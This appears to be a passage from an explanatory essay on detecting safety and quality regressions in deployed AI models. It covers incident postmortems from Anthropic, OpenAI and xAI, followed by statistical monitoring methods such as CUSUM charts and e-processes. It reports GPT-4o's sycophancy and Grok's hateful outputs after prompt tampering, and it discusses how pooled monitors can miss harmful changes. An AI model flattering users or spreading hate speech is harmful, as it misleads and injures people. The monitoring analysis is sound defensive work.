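OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests and to let behaviour problems block a release, even when the only evidence is testers' impressions and the A/B results look good. It also promised an early trial for volunteers and fuller announcements of small updates.

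### Faults that reached only some requests

Anthropic's problems later that year are more likely to be an example of dilution. On August 5, 2025, the company began mistakenly sending some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) puts the initial share at about 0.8%. On August 29, a routine change in how the company balanced load between servers sent many more requests to the wrong ones. The share peaked at 16% of Sonnet 4 requests during one hour on August 31.

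Two more faults began in late August. A misconfiguration on servers with Google's TPU chips sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. A rewrite of the code that selects each token exposed a compiler bug that could exclude the most likely token. An earlier workaround had been hiding that bug, and Anthropic removed the workaround because it believed it had fixed the underlying problem.

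The effect of the misrouting depended on how people reached the model. About 30% of those who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had at least one message go to the wrong server. On Amazon's Bedrock service, the affected share of Sonnet 4 requests peaked at 0.18%, and on Google's Vertex AI it stayed below 0.0004%. Routing was "sticky", so follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server. Anthropic's first status notice, *Model output quality* (2025), referred to a "small percentage" of requests. That fits the 0.8% in early August, but the share of requests understates how bad the service was for someone stuck on the wrong server.

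Anthropic normally relied on benchmarks, safety evaluations, performance metrics, spot checks and a small trial release. Its evaluations didn't detect the deterioration users were reporting. Anthropic hasn't said how much worse the answers to misrouted requests were, but if they had succeeded 20 percentage points less often, the overall success rate would have fallen by 0.16 points in early August and by 3.2 points in the worst hour. A routine benchmark would almost certainly miss the 0.16-point drop.

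Dilution explains only part of the failure. Willison quotes Anthropic's admission that its evaluations missed the problem partly because "Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes". A test that scores only the final result can therefore miss a fault even on an affected server. Anthropic also promised to start running quality evaluations continuously on its production systems. If its earlier tests never passed through the faulty router, splitting the results could not have revealed the misrouting. The compiler bug was even harder to catch because it appeared only with certain batch sizes and settings, and could come and go depending on whether engineers had turned on debugging tools.

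User complaints were the useful signal, but Anthropic struggled to interpret them. The three faults produced different symptoms on different platforms, so together the reports looked like random variation. When complaints jumped on August 29, the company didn't immediately connect them with that day's load-balancing change. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations that users hadn't reported.

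Besides continuous testing, Anthropic promised more sensitive evaluations and better tools for investigating complaints, and it added a test for unexpected characters. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes a commenter, Mike Hearn, who criticised the apparent lack of unit tests, which check one piece of code at a time. His criticism is fair for the compiler bug, because a direct check that the software keeps the most likely token is far more sensitive than waiting for a benchmark score to fall, provided the test covers the batch sizes that trigger the fault. Anthropic described all three faults as quality problems and reported no increase in harmful answers.

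OpenAI found a clearer case of dilution that autumn, when users complained that its coding agent, Codex, had got worse. According to *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025), neither the company's own use nor its top-line product metrics had shown a problem. The Codex team then ran evaluations separately on each type of hardware and found that Codex performed slightly worse on some older machines, which the team removed. It also found a bug that made the model switch languages mid-sentence in fewer than 0.25% of sessions.

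These faults were small, and the investigation found no single large cause for the complaints. Part of the explanation was that more sessions had grown long enough for Codex to summarise the conversation and start afresh, and performance fell with each summary. Such a change in use can lower average quality without any drift, just as a larger share of medical questions can raise a violation rate.

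The Codex team moved all OpenAI staff to the setup that customers used and changed its feedback tool so that engineers could trace a complaint to the exact hardware involved. Such a tool might have helped Anthropic separate its three faults in August. However, OpenAI's public availability figures still pool all subscription tiers, models and types of error, according to its notice *6.1 Sol Degraded Model Performance* (2026).

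A pooled figure can also show a change without showing where it comes from. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a harmless quirk in which its models mentioned goblins more and more often. After GPT-5.1 came out, use of the word in ChatGPT rose by 175% overall. OpenAI later found that one optional personality, "Nerdy", accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions, a rate per response about 78 times that of the other traffic. The increase was visible in the total because the other traffic contained so few mentions. If nearly all violations come from one context, an increase there will show up in the total too.

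Finding where the creature metaphors were concentrated didn't fully solve the problem. OpenAI had rewarded them only when training the Nerdy personality, but they spread to answers without it. GPT-5.5 never offered that personality, but it still mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did when not using it.

### Three changes to Claude Code

In the spring of 2026, users complained for weeks that Claude Code had gotten worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published on April 23, traced the complaints to three changes to the software around the model.

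On March 4, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium because some users had waited so long for answers that the program seemed frozen. Its tests had detected slightly lower intelligence and much shorter waits, but Anthropic misjudged the tradeoff. It announced the change within the product and let users switch back, but most kept the new default. After complaints that Claude Code seemed less intelligent, Anthropic restored high effort on April 7.

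On March 26, Anthropic released a change that was supposed to clear old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour away. A bug cleared it again on every later turn, so Claude kept working without a record of why it had made its earlier choices. Users noticed forgetfulness, repetition and odd tool choices.

That change had passed human and automated code reviews, several kinds of software test, and use by Anthropic's own staff. An experiment that ran only inside the company made the bug harder to reproduce. A separate change in how the program displayed reasoning suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, so Anthropic missed it even when testing public builds. Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause and fixed the bug on April 10. Averaging wasn't the main difficulty here, because if none of the test sessions sits idle for an hour, there are no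 bad results to dilute.

On April 16, Anthropic added an instruction to the system prompt that limited text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100, unless a task needed more detail. Weeks of internal testing had shown no deterioration. In a later investigation, Anthropic used a broader set of evaluations and removed lines from the prompt to measure the effect of each. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction on April 20.

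Anthropic didn't publish the number of runs, a margin of error or the number of evaluations it checked. Picking the worst of many results makes false alarms more likely, though a drop in both models makes luck a less likely explanation. The original tests probably didn't cover the kind of task where scores fell. If they did, and Anthropic looked only at a combined score, the other results may have diluted the drop. Anthropic hasn't published enough detail to tell.

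InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints to Three Overlapping Product Changes* (2026) notes that symptoms varied with when people used Claude Code and which features they relied on. By Anthropic's dates, only the first two changes overlapped. The lower effort level lasted 34 days, the reasoning bug 15 days and the length limit 4 days. An average over the whole period would combine three problems with different causes and give very little weight to the length limit.

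The length limit also can't explain the complaints that came before it. On the day Anthropic introduced the limit, *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (Axios, 2026) quoted a senior director at the chipmaker AMD, who had already written that Claude could no longer "be trusted to perform complex engineering". According to *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline* (Nolan, 2026), Anthropic had at first implied that nothing was wrong and that users were largely to blame.

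This was another quality incident. The API was unaffected, so outsiders who monitored only API endpoints would have found nothing. Anthropic promised to have more staff use the exact public build, to run a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt, and to gradually release any change that might reduce intelligence. Its 2025 promises had concerned the production servers, and this time it could immediately confirm that those were working properly, but the checks on the product built on them had not been good enough.

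### Grok's system prompts

xAI has published much less about its checks. Its chatbot Grok replies to posts on the social network X, and at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14, 2025, someone changed its system prompt without authorisation. The new prompt directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. Grok began raising claims of "white genocide" in South Africa, even in reply to questions about business software.

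VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout* reprints a statement in which xAI said the change had bypassed its code review. This was a failure of access control, which doesn't fit any of the four explanations. Grok brought up South Africa in nearly every thread, so a handful of test posts would have revealed the problem.

Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that xAI had also blamed an unauthorised change in February, when Grok briefly censored some sources. After the May incident, xAI promised to publish its system prompts, prevent employees from changing them without review, and set up a round-the-clock team to deal with bad answers that automated systems missed.

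On July 7, less than two months later, xAI updated other code that fed into Grok and accidentally brought back a set of old instructions. Grok posted antisemitic replies, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". The update was live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the chatbot, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025).

xAI used ablations to find the lines responsible. Willison reproduces them, including "You tell it like it is" and an instruction to reflect the tone of the post. In a thread that already contained hate speech, Grok tended to continue in the same vein. A test that used only neutral posts could therefore have missed the problem, even with the faulty instructions in place.

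The measures xAI had promised in May were poorly suited to this fault. Publishing a prompt lets outsiders review its wording, but these instructions came in through other code, so a useful check would have had to examine everything the model received. xAI removed the old code, restructured the system and published the new prompt.

In the *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025), US lawmakers reasonably inferred "clear and significant gaps" in how xAI developed and reviewed Grok before release. But xAI didn't say in either statement what tests it had run, so outsiders can't tell whether it tested the wrong build, tested too few hostile threads or didn't test the change at all. There is no sign that pooling played a part.

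### Which failures were pooling errors

| Incident | Main reason the checks failed | Was pooling to blame? | Concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, April 2025 | No sycophancy test, and testers' doubts overruled | No | Safety |
| Grok, May 2025 | Change bypassed review | No | Safety |
| Grok, July 2025 | Unknown | No sign of it | Safety |
| Sonnet 4 misrouting, August 2025 | Few requests affected at first, and insensitive tests | Probably in part | Quality |
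| Compiler bug, August 2025 | Fault appeared only in certain conditions | Unclear | Quality |
| Codex on older hardware, 2025 | Overall metrics combined all machines | Yes, but the effect was slight | Quality |
| Claude Code effort setting, March 2026 | Known loss judged acceptable | No | Quality |
| Claude Code reasoning bug, March 2026 | Internal setup hid a fault in idle sessions | No | Quality |
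| Claude Code length limit, April 2026 | Evaluations too narrow | Unclear | Quality |

Pooling did not clearly hide a safety problem in any of these incidents. The best examples of dilution concern quality rather than safety, and the effect was slight in the clearest one. Better statistics would not have kept the GPT-4o update from users, because OpenAI needed a test for sycophancy and a rule that let its testers stop a release.

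Most of these incidents came to light because users noticed the effects and disliked them, so they don't show that dilution rarely matters for safety. People complain when a coding agent forgets what it was doing or a chatbot praises Hitler, but someone who asks for help with a weapon and gets it has no reason to complain. A small rise in harmful answers, confined to one context, would produce few complaints and barely move the overall violation rate, so a company could easily have had such an incident without knowing.

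Published failures also don't show how often checks succeed. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year and withdrew one, but the failure rate of its checks can't be calculated from those figures. The version it restored also had problems, and the count leaves out the updates that OpenAI rejected before release. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that for the April update alone, engineers created many candidates and kept only the handful that scored highest for intelligence and safety. Some of the rejected candidates may have been dangerous, but OpenAI had no reason to publish postmortems on models it never released.

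## Watching one stream of results over time

After its 2025 faults, Anthropic promised to run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems. This produces a stream of results, and someone has to decide when those results have changed. Suppose an evaluator sends 100 safety prompts a day, or 36,500 a year, to a production system whose violation rate has long been 1%. She draws the prompts at random from a fixed set, so the mix of requests stays the same. She wants to know within days if the rate rises to 3%.

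### Why an ordinary test fails when repeated

An ordinary 5% test has a 5% chance of a false alarm only if it is run once, on an amount of data fixed in advance. Rerunning it whenever new results come in adds another chance of a false alarm each time. In 1969 the statistician Peter Armitage and two colleagues worked out how quickly the overall chance grows for normally distributed data. Someone who tests after every new batch has a 14% chance of at least one false alarm after 5 tests, 25% after 20 and 37% after 100.

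A tester who keeps checking the p-value is certain to reject a true null hypothesis eventually, as Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*. Even an unchanged system has lucky and unlucky stretches, and over an unlimited time one of them will be bad enough to cross any fixed significance threshold. In *Who Drifted* (2026), rolling tests of AI evaluation scores gave false alarms on most streams without drift.

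The evaluator could apply a Bonferroni correction over time, giving each test a shrinking share of the 5%. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, tried a version in which the shares fall with the square of the test's number. If she tests weekly, the 52nd test is allowed a false-alarm probability of only about 1 in 89,000. This keeps the overall chance of a false alarm within 5%, but the later tests have little power. The correction also treats the tests as separate, although each reuses nearly all the data from the one before.

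Averaging over a long period causes a different problem, because it pools results from before and after a change. If the rate rises to 3% after 1,000 stable runs, it takes about 300 more runs for the overall average to cross the 5% line. After a stable year, it takes about 1,600. A short window drops old results sooner but contains few violations. With 200 runs, as in the earlier comparison of versions, a test misses a tripled rate 44% of the time.

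### Cumulative-sum charts

In 1954 the British statistician E. S. Page proposed the cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM, for quality control in factories. It keeps a running total that rises with bad results, falls with good ones and never drops below zero. For a rise from 1% to 3%, the evaluator can use these rules:

- add 54 points for each violation
- subtract 1 point for each clean run
- if the total is negative, set it to zero
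- raise an alarm when the total reaches 270

The points come from a likelihood ratio, which compares how probable a result is at the two rates. A violation is three times as likely at 3% as at 1%, and a clean run is 0.97/0.99, or about 0.98, times as likely. The logarithms are 1.099 and −0.0204, and the first is about 54 times the size of the second. In general notation, the total S after run t is

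S(t) = max(0, S(t − 1) + log[ P(result at 3%) / P(result at 1%) ])

At a true rate of 1%, the total falls by 0.45 points per run on average and keeps returning to zero, but at 3% it rises by 0.65 points per run.

When the chart returns to zero, the old results no longer count, so only recent clean runs can offset recent violations. In a conventional average, a good spring could offset a bad autumn. The chart therefore doesn't need a fixed window of runs. Starting from zero, six violations in 60 runs will trigger the alarm, and so will ten in 280.

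The chart's average run length is the average number of runs before a false alarm when nothing has changed, and its detection delay is the number of runs between a real change and the alarm. With the line at 270, the average run length is about 36,700 runs, or one false alarm a year. The average delay after a rise to 3% is about 370 runs, or less than four days, if the total was at zero when the change came. The total is usually a little higher, which shortens the delay. Lowering the line to 200 reduces the delay to about 260 runs but causes a false alarm every 8,500 runs.

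In 1971 Gary Lorden studied the worst-case delay, where the results before the change have left the chart in its least favourable position. Later work, summarised in *E-detectors* (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2022), showed that no procedure with the same average run length has a shorter worst-case average delay than the chart. That holds only if the evaluator knows both rates exactly. If she estimated the baseline from 40 violations in 4,000 runs, the true rate could easily be 1.2%. The chart would then give a false alarm about once every 12,000 runs, or three times a year.

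The chart can also help identify the cause of an alarm. The last run at which the total stood at zero is a natural estimate of when the change happened, and the evaluator can compare that date with a list of updates. Anthropic was slow to make this kind of connection in August 2025, when complaints jumped on the day it changed its load balancing. The violation rate since the total was last at zero is usually too high to use as an estimate of the new rate, because that stretch was selected for its bad results.

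### A score that starts at one

An e-process uses the same likelihood ratios but gives a stricter guarantee. The evaluator starts with a score of 1, then multiplies it by 3 after each run with a violation and by about 0.98 after each clean run. She raises an alarm if the score ever reaches 20.

One way to understand the score is as the money of a gambler who bets against the claim that nothing has changed. At a true rate of 1%, the bet is fair:

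0.01 × 3 + 0.99 × (0.97 / 0.99) = 0.03 + 0.97 = 1

The average score therefore stays at 1, however long the game lasts. If more than 5% of unchanged streams ever reached 20, a gambler who stopped there would end up with more than 0.05 × 20 = 1 on average, which is impossible in a fair game. In general, if nothing has changed, the chance that an e-process ever reaches a value c is at most 1/c. This is Ville's inequality, which the mathematician Jean Ville published in 1939. The evaluator can look after every run and stop whenever she likes, and her chance of ever giving a false alarm is still at most 5%. In this example it is about 3.5%, because the score usually jumps past 20 instead of landing on it.

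If the true rate is 3%, the bet favours the gambler. The logarithm of the score grows on average by

0.03 × log 3 + 0.97 × log(0.97 / 0.99) ≈ 0.0132

per run. Polson, Sokolov and Zantedeschi (2026), in *Bayes, E-values, and Testing*, show that the average time to an alarm is roughly the logarithm of the threshold divided by this growth rate. Here that is 3.0 / 0.0132, or about 230 runs. A stretch of 230 runs with 7 violations takes the score to 23. The jump past 20 makes the true average a little longer, about 260 runs. An ordinary test that the evaluator runs only once would need about 300 runs for 80% power, so being able to look at any time costs her little here. An unlucky stream can take much longer than the average, but at a true rate of 3% the score is certain to reach 20 eventually.

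When the alternative is true, the logarithm of the likelihood ratio grows at least as fast on average as that of any other e-process. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2026) proves this and uses e-processes to stop AI agents partway through tasks they are likely to fail.

### What a long quiet period does to the score

The figure of 230 runs applies only when the rate is 3% from the first run. While the rate is 1%, the logarithm of the score falls by 0.0092 per run on average, and unlike the chart's total, the score has no floor. After 1,000 stable runs, it is typically around 0.0001. If the rate then rises to 3%, the score first has to recover from that fall, so the alarm takes about 930 runs. Every 10 stable runs add about 7 runs to the delay. After a stable year, the delay is about 25,800 runs, or more than eight months.

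A single e-process also pools results, because it tests whether the whole stream fits a 1% rate. A year of good behaviour therefore counts as evidence against a problem that began last week.

Shin and colleagues solve this by starting a new e-process at every run. Most of them soon become worthless, but whenever a change comes, one has just started at 1 and has nothing to make up. They call the combined score an e-detector. The evaluator can combine the e-processes by taking the largest or by adding them all up, and in neither case does she need to store them separately. If L is the likelihood ratio for the newest run, then

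largest: M(t) = L × max(M(t − 1), 1)

sum: M(t) = L × (M(t − 1) + 1)

The first rule is equivalent to Page's chart, because multiplying scores amounts to adding their logarithms. The second is the Shiryaev–Roberts procedure, another classical method.

Restarting changes the guarantee to one about the average run length, which is at least A runs if the e-detector raises its alarm at a value A. A false alarm will still come eventually. A threshold of 20 was sensible for a single e-process but is too low for the sum, which gains nearly 1 from each newly started process and would pass 20 after 27 clean runs. For no more than one false alarm a year, the evaluator has to set the threshold at 36,500.

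For the first rule, this threshold is much higher than necessary. An alarm line of 270 points on the chart corresponds to a score of only about 250, and it already gives one false alarm a year. But the evaluator can find such a line only if she can calculate or simulate how the unchanged system behaves. If she can do neither, Shin and colleagues, whose guarantee needs much weaker assumptions, recommend the sum, which never raises its alarm later than the largest does at the same threshold.

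They also describe a way to restart that still limits the chance of ever giving a false alarm. Each new e-process starts with a smaller stake than the last, and the stakes add up to no more than 1. The delay then grows with the logarithm of the time before the change. The table compares the methods for a rise from 1% to 3%. Its figures for the shrinking stakes use a starting stake of 1 / (j(j + 1)) for the process started at run j.

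| Monitor | False alarms if nothing changes | Delay if the change comes at the start | Delay after a stable year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single e-process, alarm at 20 | At most a 5% chance of ever having one | About 230 runs | About 25,800 runs |
| Restarted, with shrinking stakes, alarm at 20 | At most a 5% chance of ever having one | About 280 runs | About 1,800 runs |
| CUSUM chart, alarm at 270 points | One every 36,700 runs on average | About 370 runs | About 370 runs |
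| Restarted, largest score, alarm at 36,500 | At most one every 36,500 runs on average | About 750 runs | About 750 runs |

A lifetime limit suits a single decision, such as whether to withdraw a new version during a two-week trial. A false alarm there could cancel a release, and the quiet period is too short to do much damage. For a product that runs for years, it makes more sense to limit how often false alarms occur. The evaluator will investigate each alarm and restart the monitor anyway, and one wasted investigation a year is acceptable if it means catching a change in four days instead of eight months. One a year is only an average, so the chart has about an 8% chance of a false alarm in its first month and about a 37% chance of none in a year.

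### The smallest change worth detecting

The evaluator chose 3% as the rate to look for, but the real rate after a bad update could be higher or lower. The next table shows how the same chart performs at other rates. The last column gives the number of additional violations that reach users before the alarm, assuming the product answers a million requests of this kind a day.

| True rate | Average runs to an alarm | Time at 100 runs a day | Additional violations before the alarm |
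|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (no change) | 36,700 | 1 year | None |
| 1.5% | 3,600 | 36 days | 180,000 |
| 2% | 1,090 | 11 days | 110,000 |
| 3% | 370 | 4 days | 74,000 |
| 6% | 120 | 1 day | 60,000 |

*You Cannot Pick a Provider From the Price List* (2026), which uses CUSUM to catch hosts of open-weight models whose accuracy has dropped, gives the general rule that the delay grows with one over the square of the change, so halving the change makes the delay about four times as long. A smaller change does less harm each day, but it goes undetected for so much longer that it does more total harm before the alarm. Evaluators should therefore check the last column before deciding that a rise to 1.5% is too small to matter.

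Tuning the chart to a smaller change helps only a little. A chart tuned to 2%, with the same frequency of false alarms, would detect a true rate of 2% in about 970 runs instead of 1,090, but would take about 400 runs instead of 370 to detect a rate of 3%. Running 400 prompts a day with the same chart helps much more, because it cuts every delay in days to a quarter, although false alarms also come four times as often unless she raises the line.

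If she can't choose one rate, she can average several e-detectors, each tuned to a different rate. *Sequential change-point detection* (2022), a review of the field, notes that the average is still a valid e-detector. The average of three is always at least a third of the best one's value, so when the true rate is 3%, averaging adds at most about 80 runs to the delay. If she instead uses the highest of the three values without dividing it by three, she loses the guarantee.

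The smallest change worth detecting should depend on how much harm a violation does, how many people use the product and how many tests the evaluator can run. If the chart would take too long to detect a harmful change, the evaluator needs to run more tests, because lowering the alarm threshold will mostly add false alarms.

### Alarms only for harmful changes

With enough data, a monitor can detect changes that are too small to matter. Podkopaev and Ramdas add a tolerance, so that the monitor raises an alarm only when the error rate has risen by more than an agreed amount. Their method calculates an upper limit for the old rate. As new results arrive, it calculates a lower limit for the current rate that stays valid however often anyone checks it. The method raises the alarm when the lower limit exceeds the upper limit plus the tolerance.

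For the safety check, 40 violations in 4,000 old runs give an upper limit of about 1.4% on the old violation rate. With a tolerance of half a percentage point, the evaluator raises the alarm when she can be confident that the new rate is above 1.9%. She splits the 5% false-alarm allowance between the upper limit on the old rate and the lower limit on the new one. This method also accounts for the uncertainty in the baseline, which tripled the number of false alarms from the chart, but it misses small rises.

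Podkopaev and Ramdas tested the method on simulated data and image classifiers, not on language models. In one experiment, they distorted pictures of handwritten digits and set the tolerance at a 10-point rise in errors. Only shifting the digits' position, arguably the mildest distortion to a human eye, consistently did serious harm to the classifier. On colour photographs, only the heaviest of three levels of artificial fog consistently triggered the alarm. The tolerances in these experiments were 5 or 10 percentage points, far larger than the violation rate in many safety checks. The results therefore don't show how quickly the method would catch a rise from 1% to 3%.

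*WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) presents a system for distinguishing a change in the inputs from a change in how the right answers depend on them. The system compares each new case with a set of older ones and calculates a p-value for how unusual the model's error is. If nothing has changed, the p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the system accumulates evidence against that, much as an e-process does. When it detects a mild change in the inputs, it gives more weight to older cases that resemble the new ones. On medical spending data, a standard version without this step raised needless alarms after a harmless change in the patient mix, and WATCH did not.

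Prinster and colleagues also measured how quickly the methods detected harmful changes in three sets of tabular data. When the chance of ever raising a false alarm was limited to 1%, WATCH needed 116 to 190 cases on average, and the method of Podkopaev and Ramdas needed 537 to 803. Most of this gap disappeared when both methods instead had to average at least 20,000 cases between false alarms. WATCH then needed 102 to 156 cases and the older method 111 to 193. The older method was marginally faster on one dataset, but it needed far more computing time overall. The other tests used images, and none of the tests used a language model. A 2026 revision corrected the theory, which had left out a necessary assumption, but Prinster and colleagues say the experiments are unaffected.

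Ignoring a change in the inputs can be a mistake for safety, because a riskier mix of requests can harm more users even if the model's behaviour hasn't changed. An evaluator who uses a method like WATCH on real traffic still needs to track the overall rate of harm.

### Tests on language models

Richter, He and colleagues (2024), in *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, tested an e-process on language models. They sent the same prompts to an approved model and to the current one, scored both answers for toxicity, and trained a small neural network to bet on the difference. They removed the safety training from versions of Llama 3, Gemma and Mistral, saving ten copies of each at different stages. For Llama, the test detected even the least altered copies in almost 80% of trials with up to 2,000 prompts, and it needed fewer prompts to detect larger changes. The false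 alarm rate stayed below 5%.

This is good evidence that the method works for comparing two models, but weaker evidence that it works for monitoring a stream. The copies were already altered when testing began, so the method wasn't tested on a change that came after a long stable period. The test also needs access to the old model, which an outside auditor may lose when the provider updates its service.

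In *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting*, Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) applied e-detectors to an AI scribe in use at the University of California, San Francisco, which drafts clinical notes that doctors then edit. The team built streams from notes written up to 60 days before and after a known model update in the rheumatology department. Monitors that learned what to look for as data arrived detected the update faster than monitors that tracked a measure fixed in advance. The change they detected was mostly welcome, since many rheumatologists said the new notes were better organised and had less unnecessary text.

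Their method estimates normal behaviour from a calibration set, and 30 examples were enough to control false alarms in their experiments. Thirty would be too few for rare violations. If violations normally occur in 1% of runs, a calibration set of 30 runs has a 74% chance of containing none. A monitor that bets on violations would then estimate the normal rate as zero, count every later violation as evidence of change, and give false alarms far more often than its stated limit allows.

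These guarantees also depend on how the evaluator collects the data. Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, warns that successive interactions with a language model are often related, because users respond to earlier answers and tools feed results back. Separate test prompts can also cause trouble if she runs them in blocks. If one week's prompts are mostly about self-harm and the next week's about coding, the chart will reflect the change of topic even if the model hasn't changed. She can avoid this by shuffling the prompts.

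### Slow drift

The calculations so far assume a sudden change, but a rate can also rise gradually. Suppose it starts at 1% and rises by 0.1 percentage points every 1,000 runs. The CUSUM chart would typically raise an alarm after about 6,000 runs, or two months, when the rate is around 1.6%. The chart detects this slow drift because its baseline stays at 1%.

An evaluator who keeps updating the baseline could permanently miss a steady rise in the rate. If she always compares new results with the last 4,000 runs, the average rate in those runs is only 0.2 points below the current one, and that gap stays the same however high the rate goes. OpenAI had a similar problem in April 2025, when it replaced a sycophantic version of GPT-4o with an earlier version that was also sycophantic.

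For gradual changes, Podkopaev and Ramdas monitor the running risk, the average rate over all new data so far. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) tracks the same kind of average. This average measures the harm done since monitoring began, but it lags behind the current rate. In the example, the running average reaches 2% after 20,000 runs, when the current rate is already 3%. An e-detector would react sooner because it also includes later starting points.

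Drift can also affect the results used as the baseline. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) looked for falling performance within long conversations and found that the decline started at the first turn, within the early turns meant to define normal behaviour. Even in versions of the experiment without this early decline, detection was poor. A CUSUM rule developed on GPT-4o mini caught only 6 of 18 drifting conversations with Llama 3 70B and 1 of 18 with Gemma 3 12B within 33 turns, so a baseline and alarm threshold from one model may not suit another.

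### Results that arrive late

A monitor can use a result only after someone has graded it. If human graders take 14 days, a change that the chart would catch in 4 days goes unnoticed for 18. Better statistics can't remove this delay, because no information about violations arrives until the grading is done.

Until the grades arrive, the evaluator could track a proxy that she can measure immediately, such as the length of answers or the share of stock refusals. Solozobov (2026), in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, tested proxies on about 590,000 payment records, simulating delays of 30 to 180 days before the fraudulent payments were identified. The proxies detected every change that affected the payments' visible features, but none of the changes in which the payments looked the same and different ones were fraudulent. Proxies would likewise miss an increase in a language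 model's harmful answers if the length, tone and refusal rate stayed the same.

A language model can grade the answers immediately, and people can check a sample later. That shortens the delay, but it adds a second system that may drift.

Late grades can also arrive in a misleading order. If graders send suspicious answers for a second opinion, the clean results come back first and the chart falls while the violations are still under review. If they report violations at once and leave the routine answers for Friday, the chart shows a burst of violations every week. The evaluator should wait until a whole day's results are complete and enter them in the order she ran the prompts.

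## Watching many contexts with a grader that may also change

The evaluator's chart detects a tripled violation rate in four days only if the rate triples in every context. Suppose her 100 daily prompts come from 20 contexts, five from each, and the rate rises from 1% to 3% in just one of them. The rate across all her prompts is then (19 × 1% + 3%) / 20, or 1.1%.

### One bad context out of twenty

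Take first a single e-process (a running score of evidence) that pools all 20 contexts and looks for a rise to 3%. At a true rate of 1.1%, the logarithm of the score changes on average by

0.011 × log 3 + 0.989 × log(0.97 / 0.99) ≈ −0.0081

per run, so the score tends to shrink. It would grow only if the pooled rate were above 1.8%, which would take a tripled rate in nine of the 20 contexts. The chance that it ever reaches the alarm line of 20 is below 8%, hardly more than the 5% limit for a system that hasn't changed.

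The evaluator could instead tune the pooled e-process to 1.1%. Its score would then grow, but the score's natural logarithm would rise by only 0.000049 per run. The natural logarithm of 20 is about 3.0, so reaching a score of 20 would take about 3.0 / 0.000049, or 61,000 runs, which is 20 months of testing.

Now suppose she runs a separate e-process in each context. The Bonferroni correction gives each one a false-alarm allowance of 0.25%, which raises its alarm line from 20 to 400. In the affected context, the logarithm of the score grows by 0.0132 per run, as it did when the whole stream was at 3%. The alarm therefore takes log 400 / 0.0132, or about 455 runs in that context. Each of the other 19 contexts also uses 455 runs, so the total is about 9,100 runs, or three months.

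The pooled monitor has the advantage when the change affects every context. The next table gives the total number of runs across all 20 contexts, assuming the change comes at the start and each monitor is set to detect the rate that will actually occur in its data.

| Change | Pooled monitor | Separate monitors |
|---|---|---|
| One context rises from 1% to 3% | About 61,000 | About 9,100 |
| Every context rises from 1% to 1.1% | About 61,000 | About 800,000 |
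| Every context rises from 1% to 3% | About 230 | About 2,400 |

The first two rows describe the same number of additional violations. In the last two rows, the figure for the separate monitors is the typical time until the first of the 20 reaches its threshold. If the rate triples in only about four contexts, the two approaches detect the change about equally fast, much as in the fixed-sample comparison.

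For a product that runs for years, she would use CUSUM charts, which restart themselves. A chart with its line at 270 points gives a false alarm about once in every 36,700 runs it receives. Twenty such charts share 36,500 runs a year, so together they give about one false alarm a year, the same as a single pooled chart with the same line. The drawback is that each chart receives only five results a day, and the chart in the bad context needs about 370 results, which takes 74 days. A pooled chart with the same line would take about 200 days on average to react to a rate of 1.1%, and an alarm that slow is hard to tell from the yearly false one.

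### Running both kinds of monitor

As in the fixed-sample check, the evaluator can run both kinds of monitor and split the false-alarm allowance between them. If each kind gets 2.5%, the pooled alarm line doubles from 20 to 40 and the separate lines double from 400 to 800. Doubling a line adds log 2 / 0.0132, or about 53 runs, to the wait to detect a rate of 3%. A change in every context then takes about 280 runs to detect instead of 230, and a change in one context takes about 510 runs there instead of 455, increases far smaller than the delay from choosing the wrong monitor.

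Mathematical work on other kinds of data supports this approach. In *High-dimensional, multiscale online changepoint detection*, Chen, Wang and Samworth (2020) ran tests for concentrated and widespread changes side by side, with slightly higher alarm lines. They proved that the combination's bound on the delay is within a constant factor of the better test's bound for each type of change. The boundary between concentrated and widespread changes is again at about the square root of the number of streams. The proofs assume normally distributed data, and the delay can still be long even when it is within a constant factor of the better bound.

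The separate monitors can have unequal shares of the allowance. *E-values as unnormalized weights in multiple testing* (2022) describes the standard rule for p-values, under which the limit on false alarms holds for any fixed weights that average to one. Suppose the evaluator worries most about weapons requests and gives that context half of the 5%. Its alarm line falls from 400 to 40, and its wait falls from 455 runs to about 280. The other 19 contexts share the rest equally, which raises their lines to 760 and their waits to about 505 runs. Their waits grow only slightly because the wait depends on the logarithm of the line. Sending more prompts to the weapons context would also shorten its wait in days.

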